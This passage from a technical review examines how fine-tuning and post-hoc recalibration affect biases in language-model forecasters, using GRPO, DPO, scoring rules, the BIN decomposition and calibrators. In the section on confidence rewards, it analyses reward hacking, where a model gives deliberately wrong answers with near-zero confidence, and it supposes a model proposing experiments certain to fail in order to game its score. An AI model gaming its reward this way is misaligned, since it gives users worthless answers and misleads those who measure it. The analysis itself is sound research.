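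This is true only on average, because on three out of ten such questions the event happens and the update makes a forecast of 0.8 more likely. The model also learns from a question only if its forecasts differ. If all four are 0.45, every advantage is zero and the weights don't change, even though 0.45 is too high. A model that gives almost the same number every time will therefore learn slowly, even if its bias is large.

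### Why a shared lean is easier to remove

Suppose a model's forecasts are 10 points too high on average, and the differences between forecast and outcome have a standard deviation of about 40 points. A single question gives very little evidence of this bias, but the average difference is about 1.4 standard errors above zero in a batch of 32 questions and about 21 over 7,076 training questions. The bias pushes the weights in the same direction throughout training, while the chance errors largely cancel. A small change in how the model turns its reasoning into a number can then lower its forecasts on every question.

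When a model makes an error on only one question, it has only one outcome to learn from. If it gives a 45% probability to a ceasefire that has a 30% chance, and no ceasefire follows, that outcome doesn't show that the forecast was too high. The model can learn to correct the error only if it makes similar errors on other questions, for example by giving too much weight to officials who say that talks are going well. Fine-tuning should therefore reduce the mean bias more readily than it improves discrimination.

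But removing the mean bias doesn't necessarily remove yes-saying. In the notation of the negated-pair test, the forecast for an event is $q+m+s$, where $m$ is the error about the event and $s$ is the amount the model adds to whichever outcome the question asks about. Suppose both start at +5 points. Training on ordinary questions rewards the model for bringing $m+s$ to zero. It could do this by removing both errors, or by keeping $s$ at +5 and moving $m$ to −5. In the second case, its forecasts would be right on ordinary questions but 10 points too high on their negated versions, where the total error is $s-m$.

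Training on each event in both forms would prevent this, because $m+s$ and $s-m$ can both be zero only if $m$ and $s$ are both zero. Prediction markets already include negated questions occasionally. Turtel and colleagues give an example from Polymarket, "FTX doesn't start payouts in 2024?", which resolved Yes.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group, to keep updates similar in size across questions. This doesn't change their direction in the example above, because the forecasts are symmetric around 50%, so the standard deviation is the same for both outcomes. But it can change the direction once the forecasts move to one side. Suppose the model now gives 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for the same event with a 30% chance.

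| Forecast | Expected Brier advantage | The same, with division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.025 | +0.38 |
| 0.2 | +0.005 | +0.32 |
| 0.3 | +0.015 | −0.03 |
| 0.4 | +0.005 | −0.66 |

Without the division, the correct forecast has the highest advantage. With it, the correct forecast has a negative advantage and 0.1 has the highest. The standard deviation of the four rewards is 0.057 if the event doesn't happen and 0.168 if it does, so the division shrinks the penalty for a forecast that was too low by a factor of three relative to the reward for a low forecast that proved right. The effect on this group is the same as if the event had a chance of about 13%.

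It gets worse as the forecasts draw closer together. Near a forecast $p$, a slightly higher forecast improves the Brier reward in proportion to $2(1-p)$ if the event happens and lowers it in proportion to $2p$ if it doesn't. The standard deviations are proportional to the same two amounts, so the division cancels them. What remains is an expected push in proportion to

$$q-(1-q)=2q-1$$

This no longer depends on $p$, so training doesn't stop moving the forecast once it reaches the correct probability. Forecasts for any event with a chance below 50% keep falling toward zero, as they would if the penalty were the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome.

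Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, demonstrated this with a simple model that chose a probability between 1% and 99% for each of 20 categories of question. When trained on the log score with the division, the model learned to give 1% to every category with a true chance below one half and 99% to the rest. Its ECE was 0.239, against 0.002 without the division. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disabling a gene would have a strong effect on a cell, and the ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. They also showed that subtracting the group average is harmless because, in expectation, it only multiplies the true advantage by $(K-1)/K$.

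News questions produce the same pattern. In Turtel and colleagues' 2025 experiments, a model trained with standard GRPO put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% for a model trained without the division. The standard GRPO model answered 0.000 when asked whether Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference with Macron, reasoning that this was extremely unlikely. The model trained without the division sometimes wrote gibberish or switched to Chinese halfway through an answer, so the researchers added penalties for such text. *AlphaBet* (2026) tested GLM-4.5-Air with the Brier and log rewards. With either reward, the division made forecasts too extreme and worsened both scores, mostly through poorer calibration.

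On a set where most events are unlikely, standard GRPO will tend to lower the average forecast even if the model had no bias to begin with. A fall in the mean bias could then be a sign of overconfidence rather than a cure for yes-saying. The version without the division is usually called Dr. GRPO, after *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which also removed the division by answer length.

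### Staying close to the starting model

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, to stop the training from damaging its other abilities. The penalty is a weight $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities that the new model gives to texts differ from the old ones. If training reaches the best compromise, the new model produces a forecast $p$ with a probability proportional to

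$$\pi_{\text{start}}(p)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\text{expected reward of }p}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose the starting model's forecasts on a question follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$. With the Brier reward, the new mean is then

$$\frac{\beta\mu+2vq}{\beta+2v}$$

which lies between the old forecast and the true chance. For a starting mean of 0.45, a standard deviation of 0.10, a true chance of 0.30 and $\beta=0.005$, it is 0.33. A fifth of the error survives, and more training wouldn't remove it.

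Turtel and colleagues leave the penalty out of their scoring-rule study for this reason. In their 2025 experiments, they gave the penalty an initial weight of 0.005 but regularly replaced the comparison model with the current one. Such a penalty slows changes to the forecasts without permanently tying them to their starting point.

### Copying forecasts that beat the crowd

Halawi and colleagues had earlier fine-tuned GPT-4 without reinforcement learning. For each question and forecast date, they generated up to 16 forecasts with reasoning, using two sets of articles, four prompts and two models, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. They kept a forecast only if its Brier score was better than the human crowd's. Of 73,632 forecasts, 13,253 (18%) met this standard, and they trained GPT-4 to reproduce the 6,000 most recent of these, including their reasoning. The training inputs left out the detailed instructions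 on how to reason, so the model had to learn which approach suited which question.

Selecting forecasts that beat the crowd rewards luck, because the outcome decides which ones do. If the crowd correctly gives an event a 30% chance and it doesn't happen, a forecast of 2% scores better than the crowd's. Halawi and colleagues recognized that training on such forecasts could make the model overconfident, so they discarded any forecast more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's and averaged the rest with the crowd's forecast before training on them.

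Suppose the crowd's forecast of 30% is correct and the candidate forecasts are 20% and 40%. If the event doesn't happen, the 20% is kept and averaged with the crowd's 30%, giving a target of 25%. If it does happen, the 40% is kept and the target is 35%. Because the event happens 30% of the time, the average target is 28%, which is slightly too low. Without averaging in the crowd's forecast, it would have been 26%.

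The method is less suited to a model that leans toward yes. If every candidate on this question is 40%, the candidates beat the crowd only when the event happens, and the model then trains on a target of 35%. When the event doesn't happen, no candidate beats the crowd and the method drops the question, discarding the bad forecasts that would teach the model to go lower. Generating 16 varied candidates reduces the problem, since some are likely to fall below the crowd's forecast.

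### Ranking pairs of forecasts

Preference training uses the worse forecasts too. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel and colleagues had each of two 14-billion-parameter models make two different forecasts per question on 9,427 Polymarket questions. They ranked each pair by distance from the outcome and used direct preference optimization to make the closer forecast more likely relative to the other. They also trained control models on randomly ranked pairs, to check that any improvement came from the outcomes and not from exposure to news and forecasting texts.

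This method needs no human forecasts, but ranking discards the size of the errors. For an event with a 30% chance, a forecast of 10% is closer to the outcome than a forecast of 30% whenever the event doesn't happen, so it wins 70% of the comparisons. Training therefore favors 10% over the correct 30%, and would favor 1% over 10%. Turtel and colleagues note that the Brier score discourages overconfidence by penalizing large errors more heavily, but this doesn't change which of two forecasts ranks higher. Only the method's built-in pull toward the starting model and the limited amount of training limit how extreme the forecasts become.

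The results fit this account. After training, DeepSeek-R1 14B had more forecasts with a Brier score below 0.05 (32.8%, up from 23.2%) and slightly more with one above 0.5 (8.5%, up from 7.5%), as expected if forecasts moved toward 0% and 100%. On questions that mostly resolve No, ranking also lowers the average forecast, so it acts against a lean toward yes. But unlike reinforcement learning with a proper score, ranking doesn't reward stopping at the right probability.

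### Confidence in one's own answer

A related method trains a model to judge whether its own answer is right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call it reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model answers a question, analyzes its uncertainty and states a confidence $c$. With $z=1$ for a correct answer and $z=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=z-(c-z)^2$$

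If the answer has a chance $a$ of being right, the best confidence is $a$, and the expected reward is then

$$a-a(1-a)=a^2$$

This rises with $a$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions with some of the relevant paragraphs removed, so that the model had to notice when it lacked evidence. Its ECE was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model rewarded only for correct answers.

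The log score doesn't work here. With it, the best expected reward is $a+a\ln a+(1-a)\ln(1-a)$, which is −0.19 for an answer with an even chance of being right. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence near zero gets a reward of almost 0, so the model would do better to give one whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, and show that it can occur in training on practical datasets. They prove that the Brier term is safe only if its weight is at most 1. With a weight of 2, the expected reward is $a(2a-1)$, so a deliberately wrong answer gets a higher reward whenever $a$ is below one half.

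A model that forecasts a world event can't raise its score this way because it can't influence the outcome, so the Brier or log score can be the whole reward. The risk would return if models chose the events they forecast, as in Kanke's study of forecasts about experiments. A model rewarded only on its Brier score could then propose experiments that were certain to fail and forecast their failure.

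When the answer is free text, as in the open-ended forecasting questions of *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), it is natural to ask a model for its confidence. On a yes-or-no question, the answer and its confidence together give a probability for the event, so 70% confidence in No is a 30% chance of Yes. The squared error is the same either way, so a Brier reward for confidence can correct a lean toward yes. But confidence statistics that pool the Yes and No answers can't reveal the lean. Suppose a model answers Yes to 100 questions and No to another 100, always with 70% confidence, and is right on 50 of the Yes answers and 90 of the No answers. It is right 70% of the time overall, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated. However, its implied probabilities of Yes average 50%, while 30% of the events happened, which is a mean bias of +20 points.

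## How much of the error has fine-tuning removed?

The scoring-rule study by Turtel and colleagues provides the best-controlled measurement. They trained the same model five times, changing only the reward. Training cut the model's Brier score by up to 11% and its ECE by up to 60%. Lower systematic bias seems to account for a little over half of the best improvements in the Brier score.

### Five rewards for the same model

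Each run started from OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B and lasted 200 steps. The questions covered politics, economics, business, science and sports, and had forecast horizons of 7 to 90 days. The base rate was 27.0% in the 7,076 training questions and 28.5% in the 965 test questions. The researchers scored five forecasts per test question from each model, or 4,825 per model.

Besides the Brier and log scores, they used three less familiar proper scores as rewards. The spherical score treats the forecast as a vector of two probabilities, and divides the probability of the actual outcome by the vector's length:

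$$S=\frac{yp+(1-y)(1-p)}{\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}}$$

The other two belong to the beta family, in which a weight function $w$ determines where on the probability scale errors cost most:

$$S=-y\int_p^1(1-u)\,w(u)\,du-(1-y)\int_0^p u\,w(u)\,du$$

For Beta(2,8), $w$ is a beta distribution concentrated on low probabilities, with its peak at 12.5%. For Beta(8,8), it is concentrated around 50%.

Under all five rules, if an event has a true chance $q$, the slope of the expected reward at a forecast $p$ is $w(p)(q-p)$. The weight $w$ is $2$ for the Brier score and $1/(p(1-p))$ for the log score, so the rules differ in how strongly they correct errors in different parts of the scale. The table shows the strength of the correction relative to the correction for an equally large error near 50%.

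| Reward | Near 10% | Near 30% | Near 50% | Near 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Brier | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spherical | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Beta(2,8) | 12 | 6.3 | 1 | 0.003 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.0008 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.04 |

### Results on the test questions

| Reward | Brier | ECE | Log score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.1861 | 0.1099 | −0.5585 | 0.7248 |
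| Log | 0.1653 | 0.0434 | −0.5132 | 0.7407 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.0568 | −0.5185 | 0.7511 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.0538 | −0.5273 | 0.7353 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.0449 | −0.5223 | 0.7372 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.0954 | −0.5536 | 0.7366 |

Always answering 28.5%, the base rate, would have earned a Brier score of 0.2038 on these questions. The starting model beat that score by 9% and the Brier-trained model beat it by 19%, so training roughly doubled the model's advantage over the base rate. The 95% confidence interval for the Brier-trained model's improvement over the starting model runs from 0.012 to 0.031.

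Turtel and colleagues write that the trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the starting model, and that their calibration curves were generally closer to the diagonal. Since the shift toward low probabilities came with better calibration, the starting model had probably been overestimating. But the paper doesn't give any model's average forecast, so the mean bias before and after training is unknown.

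Beta(8,8) reduced the ECE by only 0.0145, and its improvement in the Brier score is not significant at the 1% level. This may be due to its weights. On a question set where most answers are No, many events have a true chance below 20%, and the reward differs little between good and bad forecasts there. A model that gives 20% to events with a 5% chance would barely increase its reward by lowering its forecast. The Beta(8,8) model also wrote by far the longest answers, about four times as long as the starting model's.

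Taking the median of the starting model's five forecasts lowered its Brier score from 0.1861 to 0.1788 without any training, about a third of the improvement that training produced. It also raised the AUC to 0.7415, slightly above that of a single forecast from the log-trained model. But the ECE barely changed, from 0.1099 to 0.1071, because taking the median removes random variation between forecasts but can't remove a bias they all share. Training reduced the ECE with every reward function.

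The five-way comparison used one training run per reward, so some of the differences between the rewards could be due to chance. To check this, the researchers trained the model three times each with the log and Brier rewards, using different random seeds. All six Brier scores fell between 0.1635 and 0.1682, clearly better than the starting model's. The ECE varied much more, from 0.031 to 0.063 with the log reward and from 0.059 to 0.073 with the Brier reward. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.02 to 0.03 by chance on a test of this size, so the best runs were close to the lowest level of miscalibration that can be detected with this test.

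Averaging over three seeds also reduces the apparent gain in discrimination. The Brier-trained model's AUC of 0.7511 was the best in the main comparison, but the three-seed average was 0.7395 for both rewards, which lowers the gain over the starting model from 0.026 to 0.015.

### Bias, information and noise

Turtel and colleagues used the bias–information–noise (BIN) model to find out which kinds of error had shrunk. Two of them, Ville Satopää and Philip Tetlock, had published it with other colleagues in 2021. The model assumes that each question has a hidden quantity, drawn from a bell curve, and that the event happens if this quantity is above zero. It also assumes that the forecaster's probability is based on a distorted version of the quantity.

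Three numbers describe the distortion. Bias is a constant shift that makes every event look more likely, or less likely, than it is. Information is how much of the hidden quantity's variation the forecaster picks up. Noise is variation in the forecaster's impression that is unrelated to the outcome, such as random differences between answers to the same question.

The researchers estimated these numbers from the forecasts and outcomes, then calculated how much each change would lower the expected Brier score. The table gives each reduction as a percentage of the starting model's expected score. A negative percentage means that kind of error grew.

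| Reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Total | Bias as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.06 | 1.29 | 2.60 | 9.95 | 61% |
| Brier | 5.75 | 3.70 | 0.44 | 9.89 | 58% |
| Spherical | 6.35 | 2.16 | −0.38 | 8.13 | 78% |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.63 | 1.90 | 0.36 | 8.89 | 75% |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.73 | 3.68 | −1.57 | 5.84 | 64% |

Lower bias contributed most to the reduction in error with every reward, though only narrowly with Beta(8,8). The log and Brier rewards reduced total error by almost the same amount, but the log reward made the forecasts less noisy and the Brier reward made them more informative. This difference also appeared across the three seeds. It is compatible with the equal AUCs, because less noise and more information both improve a ranking.

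These are estimates from the BIN model, which fits the data imperfectly. The observed Brier scores fell by 11.2% with the log reward and 11.4% with the Brier reward, between one and two percentage points more than the BIN totals. "Bias" here also covers any shift in the overall level of the forecasts, whatever caused it. It could fall because the language model learned to hedge less toward 50%, so the table is not evidence that training removed acquiescence bias in particular.

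### An upper limit from the calibration error

A second estimate doesn't depend on bell curves. Since the mean bias can't exceed the ECE, and a constant shift saves the square of the mean bias, the most that such a shift could have saved the starting model is

$$0.1099^2\approx0.0121$$

The Brier-trained model's Brier score improved by 0.0213. A constant shift could account for at most 57% of that, or possibly slightly more if shifted forecasts that fell below zero were reset to zero. The rest must have come from other changes, such as correcting different parts of the scale by different amounts or ranking the events better.

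This share is an upper limit. If the starting model's mean bias was 8 points instead of 11, the shift would have saved only 0.0064, or 30% of the gain. The BIN estimate of 5.75% corresponds to about 0.011, which is close to the upper limit. The two methods agree only if nearly all of the starting model's calibration error was in the same direction. They needn't match exactly, because the BIN shift moves forecasts near 50% further than forecasts near 0% or 100%.

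### What the experiment can't settle

The study used one starting model, one set of training settings and one method of generating questions. The base rates of the training and test questions differed by only 1.5 points. The models' better discrimination shows that they learned more than the training base rate, but not that their average forecast would be right on questions with a different base rate.

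The researchers didn't recalibrate the starting model's forecasts for comparison, so we can't tell from the study how much of the gain required changing the weights. They also have a commercial interest in the result, because three of the five work at Lightning Rod Labs, which offers to train custom prediction agents (*Foresight-32B Beats Frontier LLMs on Live Polymarket Predictions*).

### Gains in other forecasters

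*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) put the gains from early outcome-based training at 5–10% of the Brier score. Later studies report larger gains. In the table below, the first row comes from Turtel and colleagues' 2025 reinforcement learning experiments, the next two from *Future-as-Label* (Turtel and colleagues), and the last from *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim, 2026). The final column applies the same ceiling as above.

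| Starting model | Test questions | Brier before and after | ECE before and after | Most a constant shift could have saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215, 0.192 | 0.089, 0.054 | 0.008 of 0.023 |
| Qwen3-32B | 500 generated from news | 0.243, 0.198 | 0.173, 0.060 | 0.030 of 0.045 |
| Qwen3-32B | 293 from Metaculus | 0.247, 0.179 | 0.218, 0.104 | 0.047 of 0.068 |
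| GPT-OSS-120B | 452 on supply chains | 0.143, 0.079 | 0.174, 0.053 | 0.030 of 0.064 |

The share that a constant shift could explain ranges from about a third for the Polymarket questions to 70% for the Metaculus questions. The largest gains came from models that started badly. Before training, Qwen3-32B scored barely better than always answering 50%. Taking the median of seven forecasts changed its Brier score by less than 0.01 on either set, and made it slightly worse on the generated questions, so random variation was not the main source of its error.

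None of these headline results includes an average forecast, so the direction of the bias must be inferred from other evidence. The best evidence comes from the supply-chain study. Each question asked whether an index of disruption for a country or product would rise by more than one standard deviation in the following month. This happened in only 10.4% of the test cases. Forecasts of such rare events have little room to be too low, so the starting model's average gap of 17.4 points must have been mostly overestimation. GPT-5 had a gap of 13.0 points on the same questions. Both models scored worse than a constant forecast of 14.9%, the rate in the training data.

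The trained model beat that constant forecast, scoring 0.079 against 0.095. According to an automated evaluator, the share of answers that started from a base rate also rose from 9% to 50%. The prompt contained a clue to the base rate, because a rise of more than one standard deviation happens about 16% of the time if changes follow a bell curve. Training may have taught the model to use this kind of clue.

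Turtel and colleagues also tested the model on questions with a lower base rate than its training questions. A model that had learned to match the training rate of 14.9% would have forecast 4.5 points too high on average. The trained model's ECE of 5.3 points could reflect an overestimate carried over from the training data, but they don't report whether its remaining error was upward or downward.

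Developers outside Lightning Rod Labs have also reported gains. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026), the forecasting company Mantic describes training GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions with the Brier reward. The model received research reports and produced a mixture of probability distributions over when the event might happen. Software then used this mixture to calculate the probability that the event would happen before the deadline.

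Training raised the model's score on a Metaculus tournament from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. This is an improvement of about 0.050 in the ordinary log score, close to the 0.045 gained with the log reward in the scoring-rule study, which used the same starting model. Always answering 18.8%, the share of Yes answers in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3, so the model already did much better than the base rate before training. Without the research reports and the tools for describing distributions, training added only 3 points.

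Thinking Machines sells the training service that both Mantic and the scoring-rule study used. Its own example, *Forecasting with RL*, tests newer models on up to 256 held-out prediction-market questions. Training lowered the Brier score from 0.200 to 0.171 for Qwen3.8-27B and from 0.205 to 0.153 for GLM-5.3. Always answering with the training base rate scored 0.229. About 0.011 of GLM-5.3's gain came from learning to give answers in a valid format, because the scoring treats each malformed answer as a completely wrong forecast. GLM-5.3's score also worsened by 0.020 between steps 16 and 48 before improving again, so its final score is a rough estimate.

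### Better evidence or better probabilities

When an agent does its own research, training can improve both the evidence it finds and the probabilities it derives from that evidence. *AlphaBet* separates these two effects for GLM-4.5-Air, which trained with a search tool to forecast each event from several dates before it resolved. Its Brier score on 230 test events fell from 0.731 to 0.626. These scores add up the squared errors over all possible answers, so on a yes-or-no question they are twice the ordinary Brier score.

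The researchers saved the articles the agent found before training and those it found after, and had several models forecast from each collection without searching. The articles found after training improved every model's score by only 0.011 to 0.016. Given the same articles, the trained GLM-4.5-Air beat the untrained version by 0.058 to 0.060. Most of the improvement therefore came from turning evidence into better probabilities.

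Fine-tuning removed some of the error even when the models saw only the question. The untrained model scored 0.801, worse than the 0.771 it would have scored by giving every answer the same probability, and the trained model scored 0.765. These results show that the untrained model handled uncertainty poorly even before it read any news. They don't show whether it leaned toward yes, because many of the questions had more than two possible answers.

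### When training on outcomes failed

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) reports a failed attempt with small models. Levy trained Qwen2.5 models on resolved questions from Manifold and Metaculus and let them read old versions of Wikipedia articles. The models ended up answering 50% to every question. If 30% of the questions resolve Yes, those answers have a mean bias of +20 points, which is probably larger than the bias of the starting models in the other studies.

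Levy attributes the failure to the noise in individual outcomes and tests this with arithmetic problems whose answers lie between 25 and 75. In some runs, Levy rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for getting close to the correct answer. In others, Levy treated the correct answer as the percentage chance of a Yes, drew a Yes or No at random with that chance, and rewarded the model for getting close to the result. After 512 examples, the model got about 75% of the answers right with the first reward and about 65% with the second. A model rewarded only for the format of its answers got about 67.5% right, so the random feedback was usually worse than no feedback on the answers.

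Training on Polymarket prices worked better than training on outcomes, and it brought the same small model closer to the market's prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet was. Using prices avoids the noise in outcomes, but the model also learns any bias in the market. In a later note, Levy says that the outcome-based experiments used the version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation, which weakens their results. Turtel and colleagues succeeded with larger models and thousands of questions, which suggests that the noise is manageable with enough data and a suitable algorithm.

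*AlphaBet* reports a second disappointing result, from training GLM-4.5-Air with the method in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, in which the model learns from articles it did not retrieve itself. The model's Brier score worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on the 230 test events, although the confidence intervals overlap, and improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on a second benchmark. As an agent, the trained model searched and read less, making 8.3 tool calls per forecast instead of 12.4, so it may have had less evidence.

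Only negated pairs can show directly whether training reduces yes-saying. *OpenForecaster*, a post about the 8-billion-parameter model from *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, reports how often and how badly the model's long-term forecasts broke the rules of probability before and after training. Most kinds of violation became smaller. On a measure based on the profit a trader could make from the violations, they fell by 33% for paraphrased questions but rose by 46% for negated pairs. On another measure, violations for negated pairs rose by 37%.

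The two measures give the size of the inconsistency but not its direction, so they don't show whether the model leaned further toward yes, further toward no, or just became less consistent. It had trained on open-ended questions, so it had little chance to learn how the probability of an event relates to that of its negation. Still, the result shows that training on outcomes can improve a model's forecasts while making its answers to an event and its negation less consistent.

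## Can the bias be corrected without retraining the model?

Many people who forecast with a language model cannot change its weights. They can still adjust the probabilities it returns, reword the question, or combine several forecasts. These methods require fewer resources than calibration fine-tuning, but each removes only part of the error.

### Shifting and stretching the log-odds

Post-hoc recalibration replaces each forecast with a corrected one, using a rule fitted to questions that have already resolved. A common rule is Platt scaling, which works on the log-odds of a forecast, $\text{logit}\,p=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$:

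$$\text{logit}\,p'=a+b\,\text{logit}\,p$$

The intercept $a$ moves every forecast in the same direction, so it can remove a lean toward yes. With $b=1$ and $a=-0.44$, a forecast of 0.40 becomes 0.30. A forecast of 0.05 only falls to 0.03, and no forecast can drop below zero.

The slope $b$ corrects over- or underconfidence. A slope above 1 moves forecasts away from 50%, and a slope below 1 moves them toward it. With $a=0$ and $b=1.73$, a forecast of 38% becomes 30% and one of 62% becomes 70%. This undoes the hedging in the earlier example, where a model gave 38% to an event with a 30% chance.

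Below 50%, a negative intercept and a steeper slope both lower forecasts in a similar way. They differ above 50%, where the intercept of −0.44 lowers 0.62 to 0.51 while the steeper slope raises it to 0.70. So if nearly all of a model's forecasts are low, past questions give little evidence about which correction it needs.

Estimating even one of the two numbers takes a fair amount of data. If 30% of the questions resolve Yes and $b$ is fixed at 1, the standard error of $a$ with 100 independent questions is at least 0.22, which is half the size of the correction in the example. With 1,000 questions it is about 0.07.

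Platt scaling cannot improve discrimination when $b$ is positive, because it keeps forecasts in the same order and AUC depends only on that order. If a model gives 40% to both a likely event and an unlikely one, Platt scaling moves both to the same new value, such as 30%.

If the correction depends on the type of question, two questions with the same forecast can receive different corrections. For ForecastBench, which draws on nine sources, *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* adds a separate offset to the intercept for each source, with a penalty that keeps the offsets small. The paper warns that its results for past questions may be optimistic, because the fitting data excluded only the forecast being tested and could still include forecasts made for the same question on other dates.

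Recalibration also can't separate yes-saying from a misjudged frequency. In the earlier example, a model gave 45% to an event with a 30% chance and 65% to its opposite. An intercept of −0.65 corrects the first forecast to 30% but lowers the second to 49%, when the true chance is 70%. The pair now adds up to 79% instead of 110%. A correction fitted to ordinary questions can therefore work well on those and badly on negated ones. Fine-tuning on ordinary questions carries the same risk.

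### A fixed correction for hedging

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system from the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten agents search the news and forecast independently, and a supervising agent then searches for evidence where they disagree. The last step is Platt scaling. The researchers believe that language models give forecasts too close to 50%, probably because of post-training, and might give 60% to an event with an 85% chance. They therefore use no intercept and a fixed slope of $\sqrt3$ (about 1.73), which earlier theoretical work had proposed for combining forecasts.

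The table shows how several corrections performed on 498 ForecastBench questions. The middle column gives results when the corrections were fitted to the other questions in the same set, and the last column when they were fitted to the dataset of Halawi and colleagues.

| Correction | Brier, fixed slope | Brier, fitted to the same set | Brier, fitted to another set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
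| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Linear regression | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, so it can correct different parts of the scale by different amounts, but it needs more data. Without any correction, the score was 0.1140. The fixed slope improved it by 0.0064, almost as much as a slope fitted to the same set and more than one fitted to a different set. This gain may be slightly overstated. The uncorrected score equals that of a plain average of the ten forecasts, while the corrected score equals that of the full system, so some of the gain may come from the supervisor.

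The correction helped most with forecasts between 60% and 80%, which it raises. These events must therefore have happened more often than the system forecast, and a bias toward yes would produce the opposite pattern at that level. The median forecast of the human superforecasters on the same questions was also too cautious, and scored best when stretched away from 50%, with a slope of 1.72. Combined forecasts often need stretching because each forecaster is cautious without the evidence that the others have.

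Recalibrating with a slope but no intercept can't remove acquiescence bias and may increase it. For example, it can turn complementary forecasts of 45% and 65% into 41% and 75%, which raises their total from 110% to 116%.

### A calibrator that reads the question

*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) presents a correction that takes the question into account. Its Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator is a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, that receives the text of a question and another model's forecast. It returns a mixture of five beta distributions over the event's probability. The mixture's mean is the corrected forecast, and its variance indicates how uncertain that forecast is.

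The researchers trained the calibrator on 7,824 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket that resolved before April 2025. The training loss combines the negative log score of the corrected forecast with a term that rewards the calibrator for matching the spread of human forecasts on Metaculus, or of market prices over time on Polymarket. The log score on a single outcome doesn't measure that spread, because a narrow distribution around 60% and a broad one with the same mean receive the same score.

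The main test used 1,614 questions that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. A second test used 3,208 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market, which was not used in training. The table gives the results for Qwen3-32B. "Fine-tuned" refers to the model from *Future-as-Label*, which also started from Qwen3-32B.

| Forecasts | Brier | ECE | AUC | Brier, Kalshi | ECE, Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
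| Uncorrected | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.661 | 0.238 | 0.097 |
| Average of ten answers | 0.143 | 0.097 | 0.700 | – | – |
| Platt scaling | 0.142 | 0.079 | 0.661 | 0.251 | 0.148 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.137 | 0.040 | 0.662 | 0.244 | 0.141 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.137 | 0.046 | 0.677 | 0.258 | 0.159 |
| Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator | 0.133 | 0.046 | 0.686 | 0.228 | 0.059 |

The calibrator improved the AUC, which Platt scaling left unchanged. It can do this because it corrects two equal forecasts differently if the questions differ. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the forecaster, it lowered the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125 and raised the AUC from 0.723 to 0.742. Platt scaling alone lowered the score to 0.129, about four fifths of that improvement. (The Platt scaling in this study uses the probability itself in place of its log-odds, so it differs slightly from the formula above.)

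These scores look less impressive given the base rate. Only 17% of the main test questions resolved Yes, so always answering 17% would have scored 0.141. Neither Claude nor Qwen3-32B did as well without correction. Much of what any correction had to learn was that the answer is usually No. In one check, Dai and colleagues lowered every human forecast in the training data by 10 points, and the calibrator did no worse with Claude's forecasts (0.125 against 0.126). Raising the human forecasts by 10 points worsened the score to 0.137.

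The calibrator still had an AUC of 0.650 when it was given only the question text, with no forecast to correct. This was close to the 0.661 of the much larger Qwen3-32B. The calibrator had presumably learned which kinds of question tend to resolve Yes.

On Kalshi, Platt scaling and isotonic regression made Qwen3-32B's forecasts worse, and the fine-tuned model did worse still. These methods put only about 60% of the Kalshi forecasts on the right side of 50%, compared with over 80% on the main test. This suggests that Yes was a much more common answer on Kalshi, and that corrections fitted to questions where Yes was rare lowered the forecasts too far. The calibrator still improved both the Brier score and the ECE, perhaps because it could detect that the questions were different.

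Dai and colleagues conclude that their calibrator outperforms models fine-tuned for forecasting. On the main test, it beat the model from *Future-as-Label* by 0.004, with no difference in ECE. It beat OpenForecaster by more, scoring 0.137 against 0.157, when it corrected Qwen3-8B, the model OpenForecaster is based on. However, isotonic regression also beat OpenForecaster, scoring 0.141, and a constant forecast of 17% would have beaten it too.

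The calibrator also had an advantage in this comparison. It was trained on human forecasts and on questions from the same two sites as the main test, whereas the model from *Future-as-Label* was trained on news-based questions with news summaries in the prompt. The test prompts apparently included no news summaries.

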